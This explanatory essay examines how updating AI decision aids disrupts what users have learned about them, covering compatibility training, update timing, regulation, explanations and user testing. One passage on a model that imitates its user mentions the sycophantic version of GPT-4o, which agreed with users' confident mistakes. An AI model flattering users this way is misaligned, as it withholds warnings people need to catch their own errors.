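Developers often adapt a general language model to a particular task by training a small add-on, called an adapter. When they replace the general model and retrain the adapter in the same way, the new version gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues trained a further adapter for compatibility with the old version, which reduced these errors, known as negative flips, by up to 40% in updates such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Even this best case leaves most of the new errors in place.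 If an update had turned 5% of answers from right to wrong, a 40% reduction would leave 3%.

### Fitting an update to one user

The new-error penalty covers every correct answer the old version gave, including answers nobody relied on. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tried to protect the answers that matter to a particular person, such as a doctor who uses a skin-cancer program mainly for moles on the face.

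Their method gives each training case a weight that depends on whether the old version got it right and whether it comes from this user's own history. In one setting, the weights are:

| Training case | Old version wrong | Old version right |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's | 0.5 | 1 |
| This user's | 1 | 2 |

Other settings exclude other people's cases or give the user's own cases extra weight only where the old version was right. Martinez and colleagues tried nine settings for each user, including the ordinary one that treats everyone alike, and chose the one that worked best on a part of that user's history they had held back.

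They tested this on ten students, predicting whether each would answer a maths question correctly at the first attempt. For each student, they plotted performance against compatibility as λ varied, and compared the areas under the curves. Personalising increased this area by over 300% for one student and slightly reduced it for three. The paper reports an average improvement of 23%, but the median is about 10%. Students whose data differed most from everyone else's tended to gain more, though with ten students this pattern depends heavily on the one large gain.

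Martinez and colleagues had shuffled each student's history, so test questions could predate the training questions. Their later paper, *Improving the Performance-Compatibility Tradeoff with Personalized Objective Functions*, kept events in order and used 100 people from each of three datasets. The average gain reached 90% in one dataset. Yet the chosen setting beat the ordinary one in only 26%, 16% and 16% of the tests, so most users gained nothing or lost a little. Even choosing the setting with hindsight would have helped in only 63%, 30% and 40%. The percentage gains can also be misleading because the measure counts only improvement over the old version, so a small gain looks large if the ordinary update barely improved on that version.

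The predictions in these datasets were about the users: whether a student would get a question right, whether a volunteer would stop classifying galaxies, whether a forum post showed confusion. A student who never sees such a prediction has no mental model of the system that an update could disturb. The experiments show that developers can sometimes preserve a system's correct predictions on one person's data, but they don't show that this preserves what that person has learned about the system.

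Personalised updates would also create a problem for people who work together. Two doctors in the same clinic would have versions with different weaknesses, so one doctor's warning about a weakness might not apply to the other's version.

### Training for the team's result

Another approach is to train a system to improve the team's performance. If a person takes over whenever the system is unsure, the system's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the team's result. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues based a training objective on this idea in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020).

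In their main experiments, a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The person can always get the right answer by solving the case herself, at a cost of half a point in effort. She accepts the system's answer if its stated confidence is at least

threshold = her accuracy − cost of effort / (1 + cost of a mistake) = 1 − 0.5/2 = 75%

Accepting an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, and solving the case earns 0.5. The two are equal when p is 75%.

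Suppose model A has 90% confidence on 60 cases and 74% on 40, and its confidence matches its accuracy. It gets 83.6% of the cases right. The person handles the 40 less certain cases, so the team earns 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.5 = 68 points. Model B, whose confidence also matches its accuracy, has 90% confidence on 80 cases and 50% on the other 20. It gets only 82% right, but the person handles 20 cases instead of 40, and the team earns 80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.5 = 74 points.

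To train a system for this, the developer replaces the ordinary loss with the team's expected payoff. When the system's confidence is below the threshold, the payoff is the same whatever the system predicts, which gives training no signal for improving it. New models usually start with low confidence on every input, so they got stuck there. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a model they had already trained for accuracy.

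The results were disappointing on the measure users would care about, the actual payoff, which depends on which accepted answers were right. It fell on all four real datasets with both types of model tested. In predicting hospital deaths, a linear model's actual payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765, even though its expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760. Its accuracy slipped from 88.1% to 87.7%. The only sizeable gains were on an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea.

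One problem is that the expected payoff depends on the system's own stated confidence. A correct answer counts as 0.6 if the system is 80% sure of it and 0.9 if it is 95% sure, but the user earns 1 point either way. Training can therefore raise the expected payoff by making the system more confident, without changing any decision. The mismatch remained when Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively through simple two-feature models, so poor optimisation can't be the whole explanation. When they searched directly for the best actual payoff, the largest gain on real data was 0.007.

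Training a system for expected payoff can deprive a person of useful advice, as it did with credit risk. The resulting system was always unsure, so it left every case to the person. The expected payoff rose from 0.487 to 0.500, exactly what she would earn alone, but the team's actual payoff with the more accurate system had been 0.575.

These experiments simulated a perfectly rational user who trusts the system's stated confidence. Model B still shows that the most accurate system isn't necessarily the best teammate, but on the real data, training for accuracy gave better actual results.

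The approach could be more useful for updates if the developer knows what users have learned. Bansal and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence threshold with the user's mental model, such as a driver's rule to override Autopilot in sun glare. The developer could then focus the new version on the conditions in which the driver already relies on it.

### Switching between two models

People may also stop listening to a system that contradicts them when they feel sure. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model this in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* In their model, a user follows her own judgement when she is confident. When she is unsure, the chance that she follows the AI equals the share of her confident judgements that the AI agrees with.

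Suppose that on cases where a user is unsure, the AI would be right 80% of the time and she would be right 50% of the time. Suppose also that she follows its advice on these cases as often as it agrees with her confident judgements. If it agrees with 60% of those judgements, the team gets 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68% of the unsure cases right. If it agrees with 95%, the team gets 78.5% right. A developer would like the AI to agree with her when she is confident and to be accurate when she is unsure, but training one model for both forces a compromise.

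Amin and colleagues therefore train two models. One learns to imitate the person in cases where she tends to be confident, and the other learns to be correct in cases where she tends to be unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. They tested the system on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse.

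| System | Correct on its own | Team correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models with switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The person alone was right 65.1% of the time. The switching system produced the best team, but it was also nearly 13 points more accurate than the ordinary model, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of suiting the user from the benefit of giving better answers. The researchers had also stopped training early to keep the models near human accuracy, and the switching system had two networks, while the others had one. The switching system did better alone than with the person, so in this simulation she would have done best to accept all its advice.

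Agreeing with someone to gain her trust also has a drawback that the simulation leaves out. The imitating model learns her confident mistakes along with her correct judgements. This does no direct harm in the simulation, because she ignores advice whenever she feels sure. But a real person might reconsider if the system disagreed, and a system that agrees with her confident mistakes, like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, doesn't give her that warning.

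The experiment doesn't show whether people would find the switching hard to predict, because Amin and colleagues simulated the human decisions using 4,644 labels that people had given to 500 images. The simulated user never tries to learn where the system fails. A real user would see a single adviser whose error boundary came from two models. The switch between them would depend on confidence scores she might never see. With these photographs, she could probably manage with a rule such as "listen to it about dogs". In medicine, a doctor's uncertainty may depend on small details of each case, and she might have no visible sign of when the system switches.

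Switching also makes updates harder to check. Suppose the imitating model is 70% confident about a case and the other model is 65% confident, so the user sees the imitating model's answer. If an update raises the other model's confidence to 75%, the user sees that model's answer instead, even though the imitating model hasn't changed and may have been right. Developers therefore have to test the combined system for new errors, even if they have retrained only one model.

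### How often should an update arrive?

Even a carefully trained update may take some relearning. Suppose a user needs n decisions to relearn the system and loses l on each of them compared with the old version. After that she gains g on each decision. After T decisions, her overall gain is

g × (T − n) − l × n

This is positive only if T is greater than n × (1 + l/g). With n = 25, l = 2 cents and g = 0.4 cents, she breaks even after 25 × (1 + 5) = 150 decisions. If the next update will arrive sooner than that, she would do better to skip this one. But if skipping a version makes the next one harder to learn, taking each update may be worthwhile after fewer decisions.

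Someone who makes 100 decisions a day reaches 150 decisions on the second day, while someone who makes one a week needs almost three years. Monthly releases could suit the first person but leave the second permanently behind, which is a reason to let occasional users stay on an old version for longer.

The formula also helps developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. Suppose a more compatible version of the same update would gain only 0.3 cents per decision but lose only 0.5 cents while the user relearns. It would break even after about 67 decisions. The more accurate version would overtake it only after 400 decisions, so the compatible one is better if another update will arrive before then.

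If small improvements accumulate steadily, a developer can save them up and release them together. Waiting longer means fewer periods of relearning, but users also go longer without the improvements. If each release costs the same amount of relearning, the best interval is

T = √(2 × relearning cost / rate of improvement)

Suppose relearning costs 50 cents, and every 100 decisions the developer finds improvements worth another 0.1 cents per decision, a rate of 0.001. The best interval between releases is √100,000, or about 316 decisions. At that interval, relearning and waiting together cost about 0.32 cents per decision, compared with 0.55 cents if releases come every 100 or every 1,000 decisions. If relearning cost four times as much, the best interval would only double.

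These numbers are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones, for example by giving a new version to a few experienced users and recording when their results surpass their old level. But when an update repairs a dangerous fault, it may be better from the first decision, and there is no reason to delay it.

### Approving changes before they happen

Medical regulators have their own reason to control updates, since a change to a diagnostic program could harm patients. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This rule works for a device that rarely changes, but it could delay every improvement to a learning system.

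In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve certain changes to medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

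For example, a company might plan to use scans from new machines to retrain a program that detects tumours, and to release it only if it meets agreed accuracy levels. Such a plan limits what can change, which should make relearning easier, but it doesn't by itself protect what doctors have learned. An update like the one in the readmission example, which moved the errors onto elderly patients, would pass a test of average accuracy. Testing elderly patients separately would catch that problem. A limit on negative flips would also catch new errors in groups that nobody had thought to test.

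### The cost of holding back

A system's performance can change even if developers never update it. For example, a hospital may begin to treat different patients, or replace a test that the system relies on. The system can then start to fail on cases it used to get right, leaving its users' mental models out of date.

This decay also means the user breaks even sooner. Suppose the old version in the earlier example becomes worse by 0.4 cents per decision. The new version's eventual gain over it doubles to 0.8 cents, and the loss during relearning shrinks from 2 cents to 1.6. The user breaks even after 25 × (1 + 1.6/0.8) = 75 decisions instead of 150. If the old version becomes worse by 2 cents per decision, she loses nothing by switching, even while she relearns.

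Compatibility can also preserve old flaws. A penalty on new errors makes fixing old ones relatively less important, though it doesn't reward the new version for repeating them. With λ = 9, a case the old version got right counts ten times as much as one it got wrong. If the old version did badly on some group of patients, the cases it got wrong carry little weight in training, and the new version may repeat those mistakes. Martinez and colleagues' method could likewise preserve errors about people whose cases rarely appear in a particular user's history.

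Even fixing a mistake can disrupt users who have learned to correct for it. Suppose a program always overestimates delivery times by 10 minutes, and a dispatcher routinely subtracts 10. An update removes the error, but she keeps subtracting, so her estimates become 10 minutes too short. The compatibility score would count this update as pure improvement, because the program's old estimates were wrong and its new ones are right.

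## Can explanations, notices and training keep people up to date?

The developer could correct the dispatcher's habit of subtracting 10 minutes from every delivery estimate with one sentence. Most changes to a learning system are harder to describe, because retraining can alter thousands of answers at once and the developer may not know what the altered cases have in common.

### The same findings, a different diagnosis

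In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Hatherley (2025) imagines a doctor who enters a patient's findings into a diagnostic program and accepts its diagnosis. The developer then updates the program. Later the doctor enters the same findings for a second patient, whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant way, and gets a completely different diagnosis. Hatherley calls this difficulty "update opacity", which occurs when experts who inspect a system can't say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

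The doctor could have the same problem without any delay. If two hospitals each retrain their own copy of the program on their own patients, a doctor who works at both could get different diagnoses for identical patients on the same day.

An explanation of the current version doesn't tell people what has changed. Suppose the program highlights a fever and a blood test as its main reasons. The doctor learns what it relies on now, but not whether the old version ignored the blood test or gave it less weight. Comparing the new explanation with a saved one from the old version would help only a little. Most explanation methods approximate a model by changing its inputs and recording how its outputs respond, so two explanations can differ because of the approximation rather than a change in the model. Hatherley cites research in which such methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained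 models.

In the earlier readmission example, a doctor who always trusted the newest version would usually be right when the two versions disagreed, but would be wrong about every elderly patient on whom they disagreed. The old version made 50 errors per 1,000 patients and the new one made 20, all on different patients. Because the predictions are yes-or-no, one version is right whenever they disagree. They disagree about 70 patients, and the new version is right about 50 of them, or 71%. The old version is right about the other 20, all of whom are elderly. Hatherley worries that doctors will trust the newest version anyway, because they are tired or assume that newer means better.

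One objection is that people's advice and medical guidelines also change, often without explanation. Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague for reasons, and that a program influences far more decisions than one colleague does. The point about scale doesn't apply to guidelines, which also affect millions of patients. But guidelines are written in words, so a doctor can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Hatherley also accepts that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they come from. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent changes to the advice on protective equipment left many doctors confused and distrustful.

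### Describing the difference between versions

Hatherley considers three remedies for update opacity. One is to explain why the new version of a system diagnosed one condition when the previous version diagnosed another from the same findings. Existing methods mostly compare a real case with an imaginary one using the same model, for example by showing what income an applicant would have needed to get a loan. Explanations that compare versions would still be approximations, and they would give busy doctors more to read.

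*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a "transition report" that language model developers could prepare before a release. In its case study, one measure of the model's behaviour fell from 29.0% to 10.8% after an update. The researchers traced the fall to a single layer of the network, and intervening there brought the measure back up to 22.6%, reversing about two-thirds of the fall. Such a report could help a release committee decide whether to hold an update back, but it wouldn't help most users, who need to know which of their own cases will come out differently.

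Hatherley next considers having developers issue an "update card" with each release, describing changes in the model's accuracy, training data, biases and error boundary. He objects that nobody could maintain these cards for a system that changes every other day, and that they describe the system in general without explaining why its reasoning changed.

The second objection matters less than he suggests. Given a card with the warning "this version makes its errors on elderly patients", the doctor in the readmission example could decide those cases herself. Her difficulty is predicting the system, and a card can help with that even if the system's reasoning stays opaque.

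The remaining remedy is compatible updates, which limit new errors but improve the system somewhat less. Hatherley adds that developers can't measure compatibility where experts don't agree on the right answer, as with sepsis, which has no universally accepted definition or test.

Since none of the three fully solves the problem, Hatherley suggests that hospitals and other high-stakes users may often do best with models simple enough to read. If the age limit in a short list of rules changes from 65 to 70, anyone can see the change. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using such models, and a large enough set of rules becomes unreadable too. Hatherley's case is conceptual, so experiments would have to test whether people do better with any of these remedies.

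### What people do when the reasons change

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested how people react when an updated model gives new reasons for its advice. Online workers made 30 yes-or-no judgements with an AI's help. In one experiment they judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, which the researchers expected them to know little about. In two others they judged whether borrowers would default on loans, where they could use common sense. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's prediction and the two features that contributed most to it, and then gave a final answer.

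After 15 judgements, the researchers announced an update. Every group got the same predictions for the other 15. Depending on the group, the new explanations fully, partly or barely matched the ones the old model would have given.

The two loan experiments changed the explanations in opposite directions. In one, the old model explained its predictions with features that people considered irrelevant, such as the borrower's home state and the month of the loan, and explanations that differed more from these used sensible features instead, such as credit score and income. In the other, the explanations started out sensible and became less so. The table compares the group whose explanations changed most with the group whose explanations stayed the same. Effects on trust and satisfaction are in standard deviations.

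| Experiment | Participants | New explanations | Share of AI's advice taken | Trust | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 361 | Different | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Loans, first | 394 | More sensible | No clear effect | +0.27 | +0.38 |
| Loans, second | 412 | Less sensible | No clear effect | −0.20 | −0.39 |

People's opinion of the model went up or down with its explanations, while their use of its advice stayed about the same. The effects on trust are uncertain, because both confidence intervals just include zero, but the pattern suggests that user surveys could mislead developers who use them to judge updates.

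Participants may have been right to keep using the advice as before, because the explanations affected neither the predictions nor their accuracy. Ordinary updates usually change some predictions too, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people would notice a new explanation that accompanies a new error. Participants also got no feedback on whether any answer was correct.

Explanations left most participants with an incomplete understanding of the old model. Wang and Yin chose the first 15 cases to repeat only three patterns, such as "if the cap is smooth and the gills are close together, the model predicts poisonous", but only 27% to 29% of participants in each experiment correctly answered all three questions about these patterns. In the loan experiments, the effects on trust and satisfaction were larger among participants who answered all three correctly, at 0.5 to 0.7 standard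 deviations, but their advice-taking didn't clearly change either.

Among the same people, those who noticed a bigger change in the explanations tended to think the model had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to be improvements, and so assume that a bigger change means a bigger improvement.

### Watching both versions at work

Demonstrations can correct that assumption if the developer chooses them well. In the ball-collecting experiment by Solomon and colleagues, 69 people got only a text notice of each update. The others compared the two versions side by side: 62 on the board they had just corrected, 76 on a random board, and 73 on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

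The last group recognised harmful updates much more often than the corrected-board group. Its members also ended up with better agents, which averaged 9.8 points across 18 boards, compared with 9.0 for the random-board group and 8.1 for the notice group. The notice group's score isn't a fair measure of what a notice can do, because people in that group couldn't refuse a bad update.

At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent should play a round for a bonus. People who chose the agent had better agents than people who chose to play themselves, but only in the group that saw the biggest differences. The demonstrations apparently helped that group judge when to rely on the agent.

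Again, people's ratings were a poor guide to how useful a demonstration was. The groups were about equally satisfied with their demonstrations. People who watched the corrected board gave the highest ratings for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent, although that board helped them less in judging how the agent would do elsewhere.

The researchers had to know both versions' scores on every board to find the most revealing one. Developers of a medical program would need past cases with known outcomes. They could then show the doctor some of the elderly patients on whom the versions disagree and what happened to them.

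A single extreme example can also mislead. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 6 on another. It is better by 11 points in total, but someone who sees only the board with the largest change will reject it. Showing a few typical cases, and how common each kind is, would give a fairer picture.

### Is it enough to announce the change?

A notice that says only "the model has changed" takes far less effort than a demonstration, and it gives a long-standing user a reason to put less weight on her old experience. It could also keep her from imagining changes when there are none. In a photo-search experiment by Mohanty and colleagues, participants thought the model had changed in 57% of the comparisons where it had, and in 62% of those where it hadn't.

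Participants based these guesses mainly on how accurate the results seemed. They paid little attention to the number of results, although the old model returned far more and the screen displayed both counts. Someone who trusted the provider to announce every update would at least know that an odd result on a day without an announcement was not due to an update.

There is little direct evidence on notices. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves as finding that just telling people about an update can help restore trust after a system fails. Restoring trust is useful only if the update fixed the fault. Wang and Yin told all their participants about the update, and Mohanty and colleagues told none of theirs, so neither study can show what difference a notice makes.

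Many real notices are also hard to find or incomplete. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI companies disclose about changes to their models. All nine used dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general model name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. No company published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in use was the one described in its safety documents. Six companies' terms of service restrict benchmarking or some competitive uses, which may discourage outsiders from running their own tests. One person scored the disclosures, though a co-author checked the evidence.

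Even a published change may not reach the person it affects. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that providers announce changes in changelogs and on retirement pages, but not in the model's responses, where a user would see them. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* gives an example from September 2026, when the French company Mistral began moving accounts to a new version of its chatbot. The release notes mentioned the move, but on the screen users mainly saw a renamed option. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long, and its judgements more cautious. Because Mistral moved accounts in phases, two colleagues could have got different answers on the same day without knowing why.

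Users also need enough time to act on a notice. According to *Auditing a Moving Target*, OpenAI and Mistral say they give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but each gave only three months for the model examined. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about new releases, recommends keeping established models available during a transition where possible. Users who have both versions can try their own cases on each, which will probably teach them more than any notice.

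### Endsley's remedies

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley recommends explanations to help users gradually build a mental model of a system, and live displays for urgent decisions. Explanations should help users learn which factors the system considers and where it performs badly. She acknowledges that current methods have often helped developers more than users. A heatmap, for example, shows which parts of one image influenced one answer. Users still have to infer from many heatmaps how the system will behave on a new image, and they can reach quite different conclusions.

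A live display would cover what the system perceives, how it interprets this, what it expects to happen, what it plans to do, and how well it can handle the current situation. Endsley cites two meta-analyses that found that this kind of transparency improves situation awareness and trust. She also thinks displays can reflect changes that users have missed. For example, a driver wouldn't need to remember what version 11.4.7 does near a gap in the median if the screen showed that the car had mistaken the gap for a lane and was about to enter it.

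The driver would still have to look at the display. At 118 km/h, the speed Lambert was doing, a car covers 33 metres a second, so it travels 66 metres during a two-second glance at the screen. Part of the display also depends on the system's estimate of its own ability, which may be wrong exactly where an update has introduced an error. If the system misclassifies a gap as a lane with high confidence, the display will show no problem. The planned path would be more useful to the driver than the confidence level, because she can compare the path with the road.

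Endsley also calls for refresher training so that users can learn how a system's capabilities have changed, but she cites no trial of it. The training would also cover doing the task without the system, since people who have lost that skill can't easily spot the system's mistakes or take over. Solomon and colleagues' results suggest that users could work through cases where the old and new versions differ, predicting the new version's answer before seeing it.

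### When changes are frequent or hard to describe

Training after every update becomes impractical when updates are frequent. If a session takes half an hour, monthly updates take 6 hours of each user's time a year, while updates every other day take about 90. A developer could instead hold a quarterly session on all the changes since the last one, but users would work with an outdated mental model between sessions. Training is therefore better suited to systems that change a few times a year. Displays don't have this problem, but they help only with the case at hand.

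Some changes may also be impossible to summarise in terms that people can use. How much this matters depends on how the new errors are distributed. If all 20 of the new version's errors in the readmission example involve elderly patients, the developer can describe them in one sentence. If they are scattered at random among the 400 patients whose cases the doctor used to hand over, no rule can describe them, but she could not have learned one from experience either. The developer can still tell her that the error rate in those cases has risen from zero to 5%, and she can decide whether that is acceptable.

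The hardest case is a pattern of errors that depends on data the user can't see. For example, the errors might all involve an unusual combination of test results that the program receives but the doctor's screen leaves out. The doctor could read an accurate description of the pattern and still have no way to apply it.

Software could do it for her if the developer kept the old version running in the background and flagged any case where the two versions disagreed. The doctor would see flags on 20 of the 400 patients. If she decided those cases correctly herself, the team would make no errors, and she would have to think about 20 extra patients instead of 400. She wouldn't need a summary of the change, however many updates had come in between, as long as the background version was the one she had learned.

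Flagging differences between the old and new versions would work best for systems that give short answers, such as a diagnosis or a yes-or-no prediction. Two versions of a language model will almost never write the same email, so flagging every difference would be useless. The old version would also go out of date as patients and treatments changed, so its disagreements with the new one would become less informative over time.

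### A test before release

Endsley wants developers to test each change with users under realistic conditions before deploying it. In addition to the usual ease-of-use ratings, she asks them to measure whether people understand the system and can detect and overcome its problems. A team could run these tests with experienced users of the old version.

Teams can start with an automated comparison, because it takes little effort. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that checks how successive versions of a text classifier respond to altered inputs. In a preliminary evaluation covering three updates, it made 81 comparisons and flagged 16 cases of worse behaviour, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Such a tool can find changes that don't show up in average accuracy, but it doesn't show whether users were relying on the old behaviour.

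The team would then give users a description of the update and ask them to predict whether the new version will get each of a set of past cases right. If the system is right 98% of the time, someone who always predicts success will score about 98% on a representative sample without knowing anything about the system. The team should therefore choose cases so that the new version gets about half of them wrong, and tell users this. Comparing users' scores with their scores on a similar set for the old version shows how much of their ability to predict the system they kept after the update.

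Before they see the new version, the same users should also mark which past cases they would have handed over to the old one. The team can then count the new version's errors on those cases. This takes a fairly large sample. If the new version is wrong in 1% of such cases, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

The most important measurement is how well people and system do together before the update, just after it and well after it. Some users, chosen at random, should keep the old version, because results can also change with practice or with the difficulty of the cases. Then

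effect of update = change in results with new version − change in results with old version

Suppose both groups start with 90% of decisions correct. Just after the update, the new-version group has fallen 4 points to 86% and the old-version group has risen 1 point to 91%, so the effect is −4 − 1 = −5 points. Two months later they are at 95% and 92%, and the effect is 5 − 2 = +3 points. The team now knows that the update is worth having and that its users need help at the start.

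The last measurement requires people to use the new version, so the team would need to release it to a small group first. That group can also provide the missing evidence on notices. Half of its members, chosen at random, would get only an announcement, and the other half would also get a description of the change and practice on cases where the versions differ. If the second half avoids most of the early drop, everyone should get the practice. If both halves do equally badly, the developer should make the update more compatible or hold it back. Average results can be good despite a few disastrous decisions, so the team should decide in advance how many serious errors it will accept.

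A system that changes every other day can't go through all this each time. Its developers could run the full test once a quarter, comparing the current version with the one from three months earlier. In between, they could automatically check each release against the cases that users have marked as safe to hand over.
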